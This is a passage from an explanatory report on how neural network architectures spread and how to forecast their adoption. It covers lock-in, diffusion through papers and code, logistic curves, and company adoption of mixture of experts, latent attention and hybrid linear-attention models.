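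This objection has some force in machine learning. A company about to spend $100 million on a training run would save $50 million with an architecture that halved the compute, which could pay for a lot of new software. Developers also train new models every few months, whereas the adopters in Arthur's model never change their choice. Lock-in is more plausible for small gains, or for gains that appear only at a scale the inventor can't afford to test.

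In Arthur's model, two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption level off. They can also do so if they suit different needs, as two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did until the 1920s. Arthur's adopters cannot combine the two technologies, but developers can use attention and state-space layers in the same neural network, which makes it less likely that either will completely replace the other.

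### Whether research has narrowed

Increasing returns would do more damage if researchers stopped looking for alternatives. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue that each breakthrough attracts so much of the field's attention that it uses up the variety its successor would need. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025.

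Research attention narrowed to fewer topics. A Gini coefficient calculated for each year from the ten most distinctive keywords in every abstract was flat until 2017 and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly everything. Many researchers also changed topic, and 53.8% of the 918,862 moves between artificial intelligence, computer systems and theory ended in artificial intelligence. In 73,089 peer reviews from 2017 to 2025, the reviewers' average confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5.

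The keyword result covers all of computer science, so we can't tell from it how many neural network architectures people were studying. The transformer is an unlikely cause of the result, because the transformer paper appeared halfway through 2017 and can hardly have changed the vocabulary of a whole discipline that year. The earlier boom in deep learning seems a more likely cause, although Lu and colleagues' three-year averages make the date imprecise. A Gini coefficient of 0.26 is surprisingly low for word counts, which are normally very unequal. Perhaps most of the keywords were rare terms that appeared in only a few papers.

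Since 53.8% of the moves ended in artificial intelligence, at most 46.2% could have led out of it, so the field had a net gain of at least 70,000 moves. But these moves took place over 36 years, not just since 2017. Lu and colleagues assign each researcher every year to the field in which they published most of their papers that year, so someone who publishes one paper a year can count as moving by writing a single paper on a different subject. Their category of artificial intelligence includes fuzzy logic and recommender systems, so researchers who move into it don't necessarily work on transformers.

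The fall in reviewers' confidence could matter, because confidence was the best predictor of later citations among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014. But ICLR is the only conference in the sample with reviews from every year. The NeurIPS reviews start in 2021, and those from most of the other conferences start in 2023 or later. Part of the decline may therefore come from the change in which conferences were included, even though Lu and colleagues rescaled each conference's scores.

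They anticipate the reply that concentration is what normal science looks like once a field has found something that works. They say their concern is whether enough variety survives for a successor to emerge. That is the right question, but their data do not answer it. Showing that the field lost good alternatives would require finding neglected ideas that do well with comparable effort. ParaRNN and the xLSTM are possible examples, but researchers revived both during the period of supposed narrowing, and Mamba appeared then too. The evidence shows a more concentrated field and perhaps some delay to alternatives, but not that a better architecture has been lost.

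### The dispute over replacing the transformer

Some of the transformer's inventors now disagree about its future. Llion Jones, a co-author of the 2017 paper and later chief technology officer of the Japanese company Sakana AI, told the TED AI conference in San Francisco in October 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers. He argued that the influx of money and talent had narrowed research, because investors want quick results and researchers fear that competitors will publish first. He compared this with the years before 2017, when people were making small improvements to recurrent networks, work that the transformer soon made irrelevant.

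In an interview that autumn, Jones said that some architectures already did better than the transformer in research papers, but not by enough to make an industry that had invested so much in it switch. This explanation is close to Arthur's, but it is hard to test because most such advantages disappeared in the two large audits of transformer changes.

Jones was due to join the challengers in a public debate in San Francisco on 5 May 2026. The organizer's announcement, Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), also lists Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI on that side. All three work for companies that develop alternatives to the transformer. Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, was to defend it. The loudest audience applause was to decide the winner, so the result doesn't show which architecture is better.

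NYU Tandon and Pathway's *The Post-Transformer Era* (2026), an announcement for a talk that February, puts the case against the transformer more strongly, saying that transformers have hit a wall, with too little memory to reason over long texts and diminishing results from scale. The claim of a general wall looks wrong, because language models have kept improving quickly since then. Their progress doesn't prove that the pure transformer is best, though, because the leading companies keep their architectures secret. Pathway's design, the Dragon Hatchling, has matched GPT-2's architecture at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. That is a reasonable start, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and rankings at these sizes often change in larger models.

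The best technical argument against the transformer is that it passes a text through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is, though this same property suits it to GPUs. Some problems, such as tracking which cup hides a ball through hundreds of swaps, seem to require more steps as the input grows. A recurrent network like the LSTM can update its answer after each swap. Most state-space models give up part of this ability because they use only linear updates so that they can be trained in parallel. Danieli and colleagues developed ParaRNN partly to remove that restriction. Defenders can answer that a transformer gets extra steps by writing out its reasoning, which works well in practice but takes more time and memory.

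The transformer's supporters also have the better record so far. Some time after GPT-3, Shazeer told The Batch that he saw no end to the improvement from making models larger, and that forecast held up well for several years. Rival architectures have had capable teams and good GPU code since at least 2023, and their most visible success has been as layers in hybrid models. On this evidence, attention is much more likely to be partly replaced over the next few years than to disappear. A controlled comparison at the scale of a commercial model, with equal effort on the software and a measure of the chip time each architecture uses, would justify a larger change to this forecast than any debate.

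### Questions to ask of a new architecture

A forecaster can check most of the following from a paper and its code.

1. How many steps have to run one after another, and does the number grow with the length of the text? A design that needs thousands of steps will be slow to train on a GPU, however little arithmetic it does.

2. Does most of the work consist of large matrix products? If it doesn't, look for measured running times, because a low FLOP count may not mean a fast model.

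3. How fast was the code for the rival? A comparison with attention should use the latest version of FlashAttention or something equally good.

4. Is the design slow for a basic mathematical reason, or has nobody written good code for it yet? In the second case, ask who has the skill and the money to write it.

5. Does the advantage come in training or in use? A model that writes long answers for millions of people may justify a design that costs more to train.

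6. How much of the existing investment can a developer keep? A new activation function changes one line of code. A new sequence layer may need new training settings, new software for running the model and a fresh search for bugs.

7. Is the gain large enough to pay for the switch, and can the people who would benefit see it at a scale they can afford?

8. Could developers add the useful part to a transformer? If so, the forecast should give separate probabilities for the spread of that part and for the replacement of the whole architecture.

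## How an architecture spreads through research papers and code

Researchers who adopt a new architecture leave a public record in their papers and code, whereas companies often keep their designs secret. The record shows fairly clearly how the transformer spread from one field to the next. It is harder to say how early anyone could have predicted this spread, partly because different ways of counting give different answers.

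### The transformer's path

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found that transformers rose to 47% of language papers by 2022, while recurrent networks fell from 43% to 7%. They started with 39,116 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication, and used a keyword filter to select 23,567 about processing sequences. A language model then read the abstracts and sorted the papers by the architecture each one used in its own method. Each paper counts once, however often it names an architecture.

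Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, counted every mention of a model's name in 7,650 papers from three leading language conferences. At one of them, EMNLP, recurrent networks fell from 20% of the mentions in 2020 to 2% in 2023. BERT and the models built on it fell from 55% to 25%, while the GPT family rose from 5% to 30%. BERT and GPT are both transformers, so a 2020 prediction that something would soon overtake BERT would have been right without any change of architecture. But among papers that mentioned language models only in passing, the BERT family's share rose slightly from 2020 to 2023, to over 40%.

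Evidence from code covers more fields. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis*, examined 55,997 public code repositories that use PyTorch, the most popular software framework for neural network research. They looked for modules (self-contained blocks of network code) that appear in more than one repository. They used keywords in a repository's name and tags to decide whether it counted as transformer, language, vision or several of these. For each pair of categories, they divided the number of modules found in both by the number found in either.

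| Year | Transformer and language | Transformer and vision | Transformer and generative | Transformer and multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12.5% | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 16.3% | 6.1% | – | – |
| 2020 | 21.3% | 8.2% | – | – |
| 2021 | 25.3% | 12.1% | – | 3.9% |
| 2022 | 27.9% | 19.4% | – | 7.9% |
| 2023 | 29.9% | 19.9% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| 2024 | 29.6% | 10.7% | 17.3% | 16.3% |

Generative projects produce images or text, and multimodal ones combine several kinds of data, such as text and images. A dash means the pair was not among the five with the most overlap that year, so its true value could be well above zero.

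These are percentages of shared code, so the 29.9% for 2023 does not mean that 30% of language projects used a transformer. A repository tagged with both "transformer" and "vision" adds all its modules to the overlap, even if nobody else copies them.

The 2024 fall in the vision column is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose transformer and vision projects each contain 1,000 different modules and have 300 in common. The overlap is 300 out of 1,700, or 18%. If language projects then add 1,000 new modules to the transformer category, the overlap drops to 300 out of 2,700, or 11%, even though vision projects still use the same modules as before.

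The order of the columns is more reliable than the exact numbers, and it agrees with what participants remember. According to Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*, Alexey Dosovitskiy was trying to make convolutional networks handle larger image collections when he saw transformers taking over one language task after another. He wondered whether the same could happen with images, which led to the Vision Transformer. In 2022 his co-author Neil Houlsby thought vision transformers or their derivatives would quite likely replace convolutional networks. Atlas Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, expected future models to use both.

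### Uptake in the other sciences

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, measured how often scientists use foundation models, large pretrained models that can be adapted to many tasks. They used a language model to classify whether each citing paper used the foundation model, modified it or only mentioned it, based on the sentences around the citation. The share of all scientific publications that used or modified a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. In 2024 the share was 38% in linguistics, 19% in computer science and 4.3% in engineering.

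The transformer accounts for only part of this use. Image models made up 62% of the use over the whole period, and many of the popular ones, such as ResNet, are convolutional networks. Scientists also tend to use old models. The models they used were on average 3.3 years old in linguistics and 6.0 years old in physics. An architecture can keep spreading through the sciences for years after machine learning researchers have moved on, so scientific uptake is a poor guide to what those researchers will adopt next.

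Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, searched titles and abstracts for 255 machine learning terms and found 4.9 million publications. The share for convolutional networks levelled off and then fell after 2021, while terms such as "large language model" and "ChatGPT" grew fastest after 2022. This fits Houlsby's forecast but doesn't confirm it, because a large increase in papers about ChatGPT would lower every other term's share even if as many scientists as before were using convolutional networks.

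### How it travels

Preprints let other groups start work before a paper is formally published. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, note that AI papers often collect citations while they are still preprints. They therefore measured how fast ideas spread by the number of days a paper takes to reach its 25th citation rather than its first. Across 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024, they found that ideas spread faster over time.

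Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining*, found a similar trend by counting the datasets on which researchers had tried each new method within about two years. The average rose between 2005 and 2019, and they suggest arXiv as one reason. But there were many more papers and datasets by 2019, so some of the rise would have happened even if researchers had learned of new methods no sooner. Their main example compares the transformer with a single method from 2005, which is weak evidence about typical methods.

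When researchers release code with a paper, as Google did with the transformer paper, other groups don't have to rebuild the model from its description. Ren and colleagues found that developers copy a lot of code from one another, and that only 7.6% of the repositories they studied load a pretrained model directly. They infer that developers prefer copying because it lets them change the design. The 7.6% figure is probably too low for neural network projects in general, because the study excluded repositories without network modules of their own, and projects that only call someone else's model may have none.

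Pretrained models made transformers much easier still to adopt. In 2018 Google spent four days training the larger version of BERT on 64 of its own chips, then published the model's parameters. Anyone could adapt the model to a new task in a few hours on one graphics processor, which gave language researchers who had never built a transformer a practical reason to start using one. Publishing the parameters seems to matter in other sciences too. In Trišović and colleagues' data, 78% of the models that scientists adopted were open-weight, compared with 48% of the models that developers built.

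The next obstacle was that each model came with its own code. Wolf, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *Transformers*, describe a software library from the company Hugging Face that removed most of this obstacle. The library gave many transformer models a common interface and a shared collection of pretrained parameters, so a user could try a different model by changing a line or two of code. This made it easy to switch between transformers but helped much less with switching to other architectures, an example of the increasing returns that Arthur described.

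People also carry ideas between institutions when they change jobs, but this seems to have mattered less for deep learning than for other topics. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, looked at 241 cases in which a North American computer science department began work on one of five topics. In 88 cases (37%), the department had hired someone who already worked on the topic. For deep learning the figure was 35%, but randomly shuffling paper titles gave 34%, so there was no sign that hiring had an effect. The figures for the other four topics were between 32% and 48%, compared with 20% to 23% by chance. Existing staff may have taken up deep learning on their own because it was so popular. The hiring records cover professors in post in 2011–12, so they provide no evidence about how the transformer spread or what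 part company researchers played.

### The adoption curve

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few potential users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

S is the share at time t, K is the final level, r sets the speed and t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half of K. Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

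ln(S / (K − S)) = r(t − t₀)

Two measurements are enough to find r and t₀ only if K is already known. The first two values for transformer and language code were 12.52% in 2018 and 16.25% in 2019. If the final level K is 30%, the left side is −0.334 in 2018 and 0.167 in 2019, so r is about 0.50 and the midpoint t₀ is two thirds of a year after the first measurement. The table repeats the calculation for other final levels to show how much r and t₀ depend on K.

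| Assumed final level | Midpoint | Predicted 2020 | Predicted 2021 | Predicted 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2017.5 | 18.4% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 2018.7 | 19.8% | 22.9% | 28.1% |
| 60% | 2021.9 | 20.6% | 25.5% | 40.4% |
| 100% | 2024.4 | 20.8% | 26.3% | 47.1% |
| Observed | | 21.3% | 25.3% | 29.6% |

All four curves pass exactly through the first two measurements. In 2020, the curves with final levels of 30% and 100% differ by one percentage point, but by 2024 they differ by 19 points.

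Another year of data would have made the forecast worse. The 2020 value was closest to the curve that ends at 100%, but the series levelled off near 30%. Percentage growth on a logistic curve always falls, whereas the overlap grew by 30% in the first year and 31% in the second, so someone fitting these three points in 2020 would have found no upper limit.

*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, describes the opposite problem as the common one. The estimated final level is often too low, because fitting software tends to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow. Some specialists don't trust any estimate made before the midpoint. That rule is hard to apply because the midpoint depends on the unknown final level. In the table, the midpoint could be anywhere from 2017 to 2024.

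Better software can't make early data predict later adoption if early users differ from later ones. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that early data come entirely from enthusiasts and may contain no information about how everyone else will behave. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve anyway gets "spurious certainty". In 2018, for example, the growth of transformers among language researchers was little evidence of how many vision researchers would want them.

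The logistic curve also never falls. A curve fitted in 2016 to the rise of recurrent networks would have predicted a final share of at least 43%, but six years later the actual share was 7%. A forecast of lasting adoption therefore needs a separate estimate of when a successor will arrive.

### An early warning from abstracts

Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried to detect the change of architecture as it began. They used a language model to sort papers by architecture and to identify whether each paper relied on the established approach, argued against it or reported its limitations. The model had to support each of these latter classifications with a quotation from the abstract. It classified techniques by their role, so an LSTM with added attention still counted as relying on recurrence. The method signalled a change when a quarterly share stayed more than two standard deviations above its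 earlier average for two consecutive quarters.

In the first quarter of 2016, 61% of the relevant papers relied on recurrence, up from an earlier average of about 20%, which triggered the alarm. The transformer paper came out five quarters later. Its five-year disruption index could not be calculated until mid-2022, so Ustyuzhanin and colleagues report a lead of 25 quarters over the citation measure. They acknowledge that 20 of those quarters come from the index's five-year window. Any measure available at publication would have the same 20-quarter lead.

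The alarm detected the rise of recurrent networks, not a successor, so the remaining five quarters are less impressive than they look. In early 2016 nobody could have known that 61% was the peak, and the alarm would have sounded even if recurrent networks had dominated for another twenty years. The same rule would presumably have given a warning about the transformer years ago, yet the transformer still underlies most large language models.

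The date of the alarm is also doubtful. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried 108 combinations of settings, and 74% produced an alarm, always between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. Those two quarters immediately follow the shortest and longest periods they used to calculate the earlier average, so the alarm may simply have occurred in the first quarter in which their method could produce one.

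Two of their other measures, the share of papers arguing against recurrence and the share reporting its limitations, would have been better evidence of foresight. Both moved in the expected direction, but neither set off an alarm. Researchers apparently seldom criticized recurrence in their abstracts before 2017, so forecasters who failed to predict its decline were probably not ignoring a widespread view.

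In computer vision, the first alarm came one quarter after AlexNet, so it gave no advance warning. It also came from a different measure, the share of papers arguing against hand-designed features, at a time when reliance on those features was already falling. If rising reliance counts as a warning in one field and rising criticism in another, an active field will usually show one. The comparison groups are inconclusive. The language group triggered no alarms, but the vision group, which was supposed to show no change, eventually did.

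Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose both cases because they already knew a major shift had happened, so they can't tell how often the alarm goes off when no shift follows. They also knew which assumption to watch. When a program grouped the assumptions in the language abstracts without this hint, the assumption that recurrence is necessary formed the 11th largest of 16 groups. Someone in 2015 would have had to monitor all 16 and decide which alarms to believe. A fairer test would be to apply the rule now to a dozen dominant methods, publish every alarm, and wait to see whether shifts follow.

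The method is more convincing for measuring adoption as it happens. When the model classified papers as relying on recurrence or departing from it, its labels matched the final human labels 88% of the time. Processing both fields cost less than $11.

### Which early signs are usable

Citations come first, often within months, but they measure attention rather than use. Trišović and colleagues estimate that counting citing papers overstates the real use of foundation models by 160%, so 260 apparent users would correspond to about 100 real ones. Fast citation is a good reason to look at a paper more closely, but it is weak evidence that people are using the method.

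Counting keywords is nearly as quick but can overstate or understate an architecture's use. *Architectures of Meaning, A Systematic Corpus Analysis of NLP Systems* (2021) reports a strong rise in mentions of the LSTM from 2013 to 2019, although its share as a paper's main method peaked in 2016. Mentions can keep rising after that share falls because a paper that beats an LSTM still has to name it. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found the word "transformer" in only about a quarter of the abstracts that had moved away from recurrence, and before 2017 nobody could have known to search for that word.

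Networks of names that appear together are also slow to show a decline. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network*, studied four decades of papers from ACL, another leading language conference. A fading algorithm usually lost its central position first and its connections to other algorithms only later. An old method that still appears alongside many others may therefore already be in decline.

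Reading abstracts for the method each paper uses avoids most of these problems, and it can work within three to six months of a new architecture's appearance. It misses unpublished work, such as failed attempts and research inside companies. A forecaster should also count separate research groups, since ten papers from the inventors' laboratory are weak evidence that anyone else finds the design useful.

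Copied code is better evidence of use, because someone has at least tried to build on it. Code that spreads across several fields also seems to last longer. In Ren and colleagues' data, about 2% of the modules found in only one category lasted at least four years, compared with 14% of those found in three. But a module that survives longer has more time to reach new fields, so this does not show that early breadth predicts survival. Comparing modules at the same age, say one year after they first appeared, would test that.

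## How an architecture enters the models that companies build

A researcher can add a module to a project in an afternoon and delete it the next day, but a company that builds the module into its main model has to pay for much of an expensive training run before it learns whether the choice was right. The company then has to run the model at a price customers will accept. Companies therefore test new designs in stages, and the later stages cost far more than the early ones.

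### From a small trial to a product

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, gives enough figures to compare the stages. The M2 model uses 9.8 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MiniMax compared some design choices in models that used 2 billion parameters per token and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Each of those runs took 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/290 of the final run. MiniMax tested changes to the attention layers at M2's full size, training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Training on one trillion tokens at that size takes 3.4% of the main run's compute, so a company can run a few such trials but not fifty.

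A modest gain may not justify the risk of using a new design in a full-scale training run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the design would cut the cost of a $100 million run by $10 million, but a failure would waste $50 million in computing and lost time. If the probability of failure is p, the expected saving in millions is 10·(1 − p) − 50·p, which is positive only if p is below one in six. A design that saved $50 million would be worth trying at any p below one half. HybridNorm and the original HyperConnections are examples of designs that failed at scale.

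Serving costs can matter more than any of this. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, while serving takes only the two that compute the prediction. Serving therefore uses as much arithmetic as training did once customers have put three times as many tokens through the model as it was trained on. For M2 that is 88 trillion tokens. Google said in July 2025 that it was processing 980 trillion tokens a month across all its products. Counting arithmetic also understates the cost of writing long answers, because chips then spend most of their time waiting for memory. For a popular model, a design that is cheaper to serve can easily be worth a slightly higher training cost.

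### Mixture of experts

The parallel sub-networks, or experts, replace the small network after each attention layer, which holds most of an ordinary transformer's parameters. A router gives every expert a score for the current token x, picks the k experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs E_i(x) with weights g_i(x):

y = Σ g_i(x)·E_i(x), over the k chosen experts

All the experts count towards a model's total parameters, but only those that process a given token count as active. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active, so it does about 1/18 of the arithmetic per token of an ordinary model with the same total. But it needs as much memory as that model, 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which is slightly more than eight H100 chips hold.

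Routers tend to overuse a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router picks it more often, and other experts learn little. Early designs added a loss term that penalised uneven use, but this could conflict with making good predictions. MiniMax relies mainly on an adjustable bias added to each expert's score.

Current models also use more and smaller experts than early ones did. MiniMax compared a model with 32 experts, 2 of them active, to one with 128 smaller experts, 8 of them active, keeping total and active parameters the same. This raised the number of possible combinations of active experts from 496 to 1.4 trillion. Scores rose from 19.6 to 24.1 on a mathematics test and from 29.7 to 32.5 on a programming test. They rose by less than one point on the other three tests, and gains that small could easily be noise.

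Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the modern form of mixture of experts in January 2017, a few months before the transformer paper. They placed the experts between LSTM layers and built models with up to 137 billion parameters. In January 2021, Google's Switch Transformer sent each token to a single expert and reached 1.6 trillion parameters. The paper "Switch Transformers" attributed the method's limited adoption to complexity, communication overhead and unstable training. The communication overhead arises because the experts are on different chips, so tokens must travel across a network and back at every expert layer.

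In December 2023 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2 of 8 experts in each layer and about 13 of its 47 billion parameters for each token. It matched or beat Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most of Mistral's tests. Meta still kept an ordinary design for the largest Llama 3 model in July 2024, citing training stability in its report. Nine months later it switched to a mixture of experts for Llama 4.

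A lack of customers may also have delayed the adoption of mixture-of-experts models. Suppose a server processes 64 tokens at once and sends each token to 8 of 256 experts. Each expert then receives two tokens on average, so the chip has to fetch a whole expert from memory to process about two tokens. A service with thousands of simultaneous tokens avoids this problem, but few companies had that much traffic before 2023. This explanation is plausible but undocumented.

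The design is now standard in large open-weight models. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists 94 models that use it, which activate between 2.9% and 20.8% of their parameters for each token. Mixtral activated 28%. A forecaster in 2021 could have known from the Google audit that the method worked, but would still have had to guess when somebody would make it stable and cheap enough to run.

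### Latent attention

Attention runs in parallel heads. Each head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of every earlier token, and uses the results to weight those tokens' value vectors. The model stores the keys and values in a cache that grows with each token. By 2024 many companies kept this cache small by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value per token.

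DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024. It multiplies a token's vector h by a matrix D to get a short vector c, stores only that, and derives the keys and values for every head i from it:

c = D·h, k_i = K_i·c, v_i = V_i·c

The model can compare a query with the stored vectors directly, without rebuilding the keys. Comparing a query q with K_i·c gives the same number as comparing K_iᵀ·q with c, so the model only has to transform the query once. The usual way of encoding word order would prevent this, because it rotates each key by an amount that depends on its position. DeepSeek therefore stores a separate short key that encodes the position and is shared by all heads.

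According to DeepSeek's report, V3 has 61 layers and 128 heads. Its keys and values have 128 numbers each, its compressed vector has 512, and its position key has 64. The table compares the size of the resulting cache with two alternatives, assuming two bytes per number.

| Type of attention | Numbers stored per layer and token | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 128 heads | 32,768 | 3,904 KiB | 400 GB |
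| Grouped-query, 8 shared pairs | 2,048 | 244 KiB | 25 GB |
| Latent | 576 | 68.6 KiB | 7 GB |

The saving is 57-fold against the first alternative and 3.6-fold against the second. The second is the fairer comparison for 2024. DeepSeek advertised a 93.3% reduction from its previous large model, which used grouped-query attention. The models' layer counts and vector sizes account for an 82% reduction. The rest came from storing each number in about 6 bits instead of 16, which is unrelated to the architecture.

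*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that latent attention also performs better than ordinary attention, while grouped-query attention performs worse. These results come from DeepSeek's own tests.

Competitors adopted latent attention at different speeds. A small Chinese model, MiniCPM3, used it in September 2024. Raschka notes that DeepSeek-V3, released that December, became widely known and adopted only after DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on it in January 2025. Moonshot AI used latent attention in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3 that December. The Chinese company Z.ai still used grouped-query attention in GLM-4.7 that month, but switched to latent attention for GLM-5, released in February 2026.

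Rivals could learn little about latent attention itself from R1's success, since R1's main novelty was its reasoning training. But R1 showed that a very large model with this kind of attention worked and was cheap to run, and competitors could check this because DeepSeek had published the weights. In effect, DeepSeek had already run the riskiest stage of their trials for them. Competitors may also have copied the whole package without knowing which parts mattered.

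Grouped-query attention remains more common than latent attention. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists the first in 96 of 138 models and the second in 36, with some models counted under both.

### State-space and linear-attention layers

Latent attention shrinks the cache, but the cache still grows with the length of the text. Researchers had been trying for years to stop that growth. In a bibliography of their attempts, Gwern concluded in mid-2023 that none had replaced standard transformers outside a few niches, which was a fair summary at the time.

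Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba in December 2023. At each token, the model uses the content to determine how much of its fixed-size memory to keep and what to add. Gu and Dao reported that a version with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. ICLR rejected the paper in January 2024, citing missing results on the Long Range Arena benchmark and too much reliance on perplexity, a measure calculated from pretraining loss. Later that year, COLM, a new conference on language modelling, gave the paper an outstanding-paper award.

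The ICLR reviewers' complaint about perplexity was a good one. In June 2024 an Nvidia-led group published a comparison of models with 8 billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens of the same data. The pure Mamba models did well on many tasks but fell behind the transformer at copying from the prompt and learning from examples in it. Adding a few attention layers made up for this weakness. A hybrid with attention in 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average.

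Linear attention shows why a fixed memory has trouble with recall. It keeps a table S, writes each value v into it at an address given by the key k, and reads it with the query q:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t·k_tᵀ, output = S_t·q_t

If keys have 128 numbers, the table can keep at most 128 entries perfectly separate. After that, new entries blur old ones. Gated DeltaNet, published in December 2024, reduces the damage by erasing what is stored at an address before writing there, and by letting old content fade:

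S_t = α_t·S_{t−1}·(I − β_t·k_t·k_tᵀ) + β_t·v_t·k_tᵀ

If the table holds 5 at some address and the model writes 3, simple addition leaves 8, but the new rule leaves 3 when α and β are both 1 and the key has length 1. In October 2025, *Kimi Linear* introduced Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, which makes the fading finer-grained.

Hybrid models still use ordinary attention to retrieve information. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces how the linear layers carry information about what to retrieve and help form the query, and how the attention layers then retrieve it.

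The Israeli company AI21 Labs released the first prominent hybrid, Jamba, in March 2024, less than four months after the Mamba paper. Only 4 of its 32 sequence layers used attention. Jamba's cache took up 4 gigabytes for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 gigabytes for Mixtral, which had attention in all 32 layers. Other companies did not rush to follow, and the largest developers adopted hybrids only in 2025 and 2026.

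Alibaba and Moonshot did part of their staged testing in public. Five months after releasing Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, Alibaba used the same mix of layers in Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion. It reached 2.4 trillion with Qwen3.8 in August 2026. Moonshot went from Kimi Linear, with 48 billion parameters, to Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, in nine months. A mid-sized model with an unusual design is therefore a useful sign that a company is considering that design for its main model.

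Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear did better than full attention in fair comparisons. Kimi (2026) claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. That gain also reflects sparser experts, a new kind of residual connection and better training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from the linear layers.

The new layers also made K3 harder to serve. Programming assistants repeatedly send the same long conversation with a little added at the end, and servers save work by keeping the results for the part they have already processed, which is called prefix caching. With ordinary attention, a server can cut the stored list at any token. A recurrent memory blends all earlier tokens, so the server must have saved a copy at the right point. Moonshot had to write new software for this. It charges $0.30 per million input tokens that it finds in the cache and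 $3.00 per million for the rest, and says that over 90% are found in the cache in programming work. At 90%, the average price is $0.57 per million. Without caching, customers would pay more than five times as much for input, so this software could decide whether the architecture was commercially viable.

Designers of hybrid models have settled on keeping attention in a fairly similar share of layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists 24 of 93 layers in K3, 7 of 27 in Kimi Linear, and exactly a quarter in both Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. It predicts that the share will stay between 1/12 and 1/4, with an allowance of one extra layer so that K3 fits. Ling 3.1 Flash, a newer model, keeps attention in 9 of 72 layers, well inside that range.

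### MiniMax changes its mind twice

MiniMax adopted linear attention early. Its Text-01 model of January 2025 used a form called Lightning Attention in seven of every eight layers, but M2, released that October, used ordinary attention throughout. Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the decision that month in a post titled *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

When MiniMax developed Text-01, its hybrid attention matched full attention on the benchmarks everyone used. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts. The team created new measures of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether those measures would still be reliable in a bigger model. Sun adds that harder tasks need far more computing power before a difference can be distinguished from noise, which is awkward for people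 who study efficient attention because they are short of computing power.

Software was the other obstacle. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens, but Sun found that many versions were limited by memory speed even during training. They also needed more numerical precision. Prefix caching was unsolved, and so was speculative decoding, in which a fast component drafts several tokens for the full model to check at once.

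MiniMax published no scores for the Lightning hybrid's weakness. It did publish them for another design it tried on M2, in which some layers see only a sliding window of recent tokens:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding frequent words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with the help of a long text in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
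| Customer-service agent, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer-service agent, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |

A company that looked only at the first two rows would have seen no drop in performance. But MiniMax had converted a model that began training with full attention, and Sun's team found that the heads that look up distant information form early and hardly change later. MiniMax's result is therefore weak evidence against models that use windows from the start, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Raschka counts 46 models that mix local and global attention.

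Sun had written that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and that the remaining software problems seemed solvable, but many readers took the post as proof that efficient attention had failed. tscholak (2025), whose team was building hybrid models, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this. At almost the same time, Moonshot released Kimi Linear, with a conclusion opposite to MiniMax's. The two companies had tested different kinds of linear attention, so each may have been right about the kind it tested.

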